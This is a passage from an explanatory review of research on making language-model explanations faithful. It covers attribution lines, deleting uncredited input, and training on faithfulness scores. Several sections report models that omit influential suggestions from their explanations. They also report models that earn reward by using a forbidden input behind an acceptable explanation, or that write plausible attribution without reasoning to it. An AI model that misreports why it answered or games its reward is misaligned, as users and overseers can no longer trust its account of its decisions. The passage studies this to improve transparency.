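Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, avoid this problem by training the model to end with a line that begins "RELIED ON". They rerun each question four times without the supplied information, such as a user's suggested answer. If the model first gave the suggested answer but gives it in at most one rerun, they count the suggestion as influential. The training line then names the suggestion and adds that the model wouldn't have given this answer without it. If the model didn't first give the suggested answer, or gives it in at least three reruns, the line reads "none". They drop the cases in between and leave the model's reasoning and answer unchanged.

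Tests of eleven leading models show the need for more faithful explanations. Nine of the models credited an influential suggestion in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of influential suggestions, but also 65% of the suggestions that hadn't mattered.

Before training, Qwen3-8B credited none of the influential suggestions in the main test. After training, it failed to credit 14% of them, and it wrongly credited 14% of the uninfluential ones, up from 1%. Accuracy barely changed, falling from 59% to 57% when the suggestion was wrong and from 87% to 86% when it was right.

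Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on influential and uninfluential suggestions, rose from 0.49 to 0.86. This gain is less impressive than it looks, because a reader can score between 0.76 and 0.89, depending on the model and question set, just by assuming that the suggestion influenced every answer that matches it. Cases where the answer matches are harder to judge, because the model might have given that answer anyway. In those cases, the reader's rule is no better than chance, while training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.77.

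When Zhou and colleagues instead trained the model to acknowledge suggestions in its chain of thought, balanced accuracy reached 0.74 in the chain of thought but stayed at 0.50 in the final answer, which is all the user sees.

The range of training examples also mattered. Training on user suggestions alone cut the score for results from software tools from 0.72 to 0.53, because the model had learned to credit either the user or nothing. A buyer using that version might read "RELIED ON: none" even though a remark in the brief had decided the choice. Adding passages, tool results and other AI systems' answers to the training improved the scores for all four types of input. It also helped with some unfamiliar types, but not with notes in the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions to the model.

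Other researchers use attribution scores as the training signal. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes training models on explanations built around the single most influential word, which the researchers find by erasing words from the input. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* reports that teaching models to prefer explanations that match attribution scores improved the match without reducing accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did less well.

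### Removing what the explanation leaves out

The second strategy accepts the explanation and changes the decision to fit it. The evidence-locking judge could still see the labels, but Luo and colleagues remove the unmentioned material altogether. Their method works like this:

1. A second model lists the concepts in the input.
2. The first model answers and explains its answer.
3. The second model works out which concepts the explanation doesn't credit and deletes them from the input.
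4. The first model answers and explains again in a new session, seeing only the shortened input. The user receives this second response.

Suppose the supplier brief contains prices, delivery records and the remark, and the first model explains that Arden is cheaper and more often on time. The second model deletes the remark. The first model then picks Arden 50% of the time, as it did before anyone planted the remark.

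The final explanation is sure to be complete only if the second model makes no mistakes and the new explanation credits the same concepts as the old one. The second condition is hard to meet. In the earlier example, 90 of the 200 explanations echoed the remark. Suppose the second model counts each echo as crediting the remark, and only the remark is ever deleted. The 110 briefs whose explanations didn't echo the remark lose it, and the model picks Arden in about 55 of them. The other 90 keep it, and the model picks Arden in about 63 of them. The model now picks Arden in about 118 of the 200 briefs, or 59%, so the remark's effect has fallen from 20 percentage points to 9.

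But those 90 runs also produce new explanations. If 45% mention the remark, as before, about 50 will omit it even though it was in the brief and could have affected the choice. Luo and colleagues saw this kind of inconsistency in Qwen3.5-9B, whose explanations attributed its answers to different concepts from run to run. The method introduced about as many hidden influences as it removed.

Tests of the method used factual questions with a planted hint and questions designed to elicit social bias. The table shows the concept correlation and the normalised simulatability gain (NSG), which measures how much explanations help an observer predict the model's other answers.

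| Questions | Model | Concept correlation, before → after | NSG, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted hint | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.27 → 0.87 | −8% → 21% |
| Planted hint | Gemma 4 12B | 0.34 → 0.92 | −19% → 13% |
| Social bias | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.78 → 0.79 | 1% → 1% |
| Social bias | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.73 → 0.80 | 5% → 4% |
| Social bias | Gemma 4 12B | 0.62 → 0.82 | 10% → 13% |

The hint results are impressive but come from favourable conditions. The researchers used only questions where the hint had changed the answer, and each input had just two concepts, the question and the hint. Deleting an uncredited hint reduces both its effect and its mentions to zero, while the question still has a large effect and explanations still cite it. This almost guarantees a high correlation between effect and mentions. A third measure, the share of influential hints that explanations acknowledge, reaches 100%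 by construction, because the only hints left in the input are those the explanation credited. On the bias questions, the gains were small and the intervals overlapped.

The method does not correct unsound explanations. If the model cites delivery records that had no effect on its choice, they stay in the brief, and the new explanation can cite them again. Luo and colleagues therefore combined removal with a technique that splits a question into parts and has the model answer each in a separate session. For Qwen3.5-27B, removal alone cut hidden influences from 12 to 6, and the combination cut overstated concepts from 25 to 12.

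Some influences can't be deleted. If the model favours whichever supplier comes first, the brief still has to list one of them first. Other influences are tied to information that the decision needs. An explanation may omit a patient's age because its relevance is obvious, and deleting the age could change the diagnosis. McMillan and colleagues' last prompt gives some idea of how much accuracy could suffer, because it also restricts the model to facts it has requested. With that prompt, Llama 3 70B answered 61% of the medical questions correctly, compared with 78% when it was given all the facts.

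### When one score improves and another doesn't

Any of these remedies can improve the score it was designed around without making explanations more faithful in general. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. They had three models write several chains of thought for each question, scored each chain for faithfulness, and trained the models on the highest-scoring ones. In some runs, the training also contrasted these with the lowest-scoring chains. They then measured how the other faithfulness scores changed.

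Four of the scores measure how the answer changes when the written reasoning is cut short, given a mistake, replaced with filler or paraphrased. Training on one of these scores raised another in 96 of 144 comparisons, compared with about 72 expected by chance.

Some of the scores may conflict, since training on the inserted-mistake score lowered the paraphrase score in 8 of 12 cases. The inserted-mistake score rises when a model changes its answer after its reasoning is changed, while the paraphrase score rises when the model keeps its answer after only the wording is changed. A model that becomes more sensitive to its reasoning may also become more sensitive to the wording.

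A fifth score transferred better. It measures whether the answer changes when the knowledge behind a reasoning step is erased from the model's weights. Training on it raised the other scores in 47 of 55 comparisons, but the average gain across all the scores was only 0.013 or 0.020, depending on the training method. Most of the scores run from −1 to 1. Accuracy rose in every case on science questions and in 17 of 30 cases on logic puzzles, so this training didn't seem to make the models worse at their tasks.

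A score can also rise because the text is more coherent. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B recommended a spa trip to improve health but wrote in its reasoning that the benefits of spas are often aesthetic. After training, it gave the same answer and connected it to a fact supplied with the question, that rest is good for health. The new reasoning is more convincing, but we can't tell from it whether the model now reaches the answer that way.

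*Truthful or Fabricated?* describes how ordinary training can make explanations less faithful. A reward model, which scores responses during training, may score an explanation on whether it sounds appropriate, without any information about how the language model made its decision. The language model can then earn a high score by using a forbidden input and writing an acceptable explanation. The paper proposes showing the reward model which inputs affected the decision.

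### Accurate for the wrong reason

Even a reward based on real influence checks only whether the explanation matches the outcome of an experiment. In Cheah and colleagues' method, the model writes its explanation after its answer is fixed. It could earn the reward by learning which kinds of insertion tend to change its answers, without using any trace of how it reached this particular answer.

The same goes for the "RELIED ON" line. A model could learn that suggestions usually decide its answers to obscure questions but rarely its answers to easy ones. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that their models introspect, and some of their results suggest that the line is partly separate from the reasoning above it. Models often draft the line in their chain of thought. The final version contradicted the draft in 2% of these cases before training and 26% after. Training had rewritten only the final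 line, so the model learned to write a better one without learning to reason its way to it.

A rule learned from examples may fail on cases unlike those examples, which matters even to a buyer who cares only whether the model is right, not how it knows. When a prompt contained two conflicting pieces of information and the one that mattered was another AI system's answer, the trained Qwen models credited it only 8% to 9% of the time. A supplier brief may contain dozens of pieces of information. Zhou and colleagues advise that in high-stakes settings, the model's statement should accompany reruns with parts of the input removed, not replace them.
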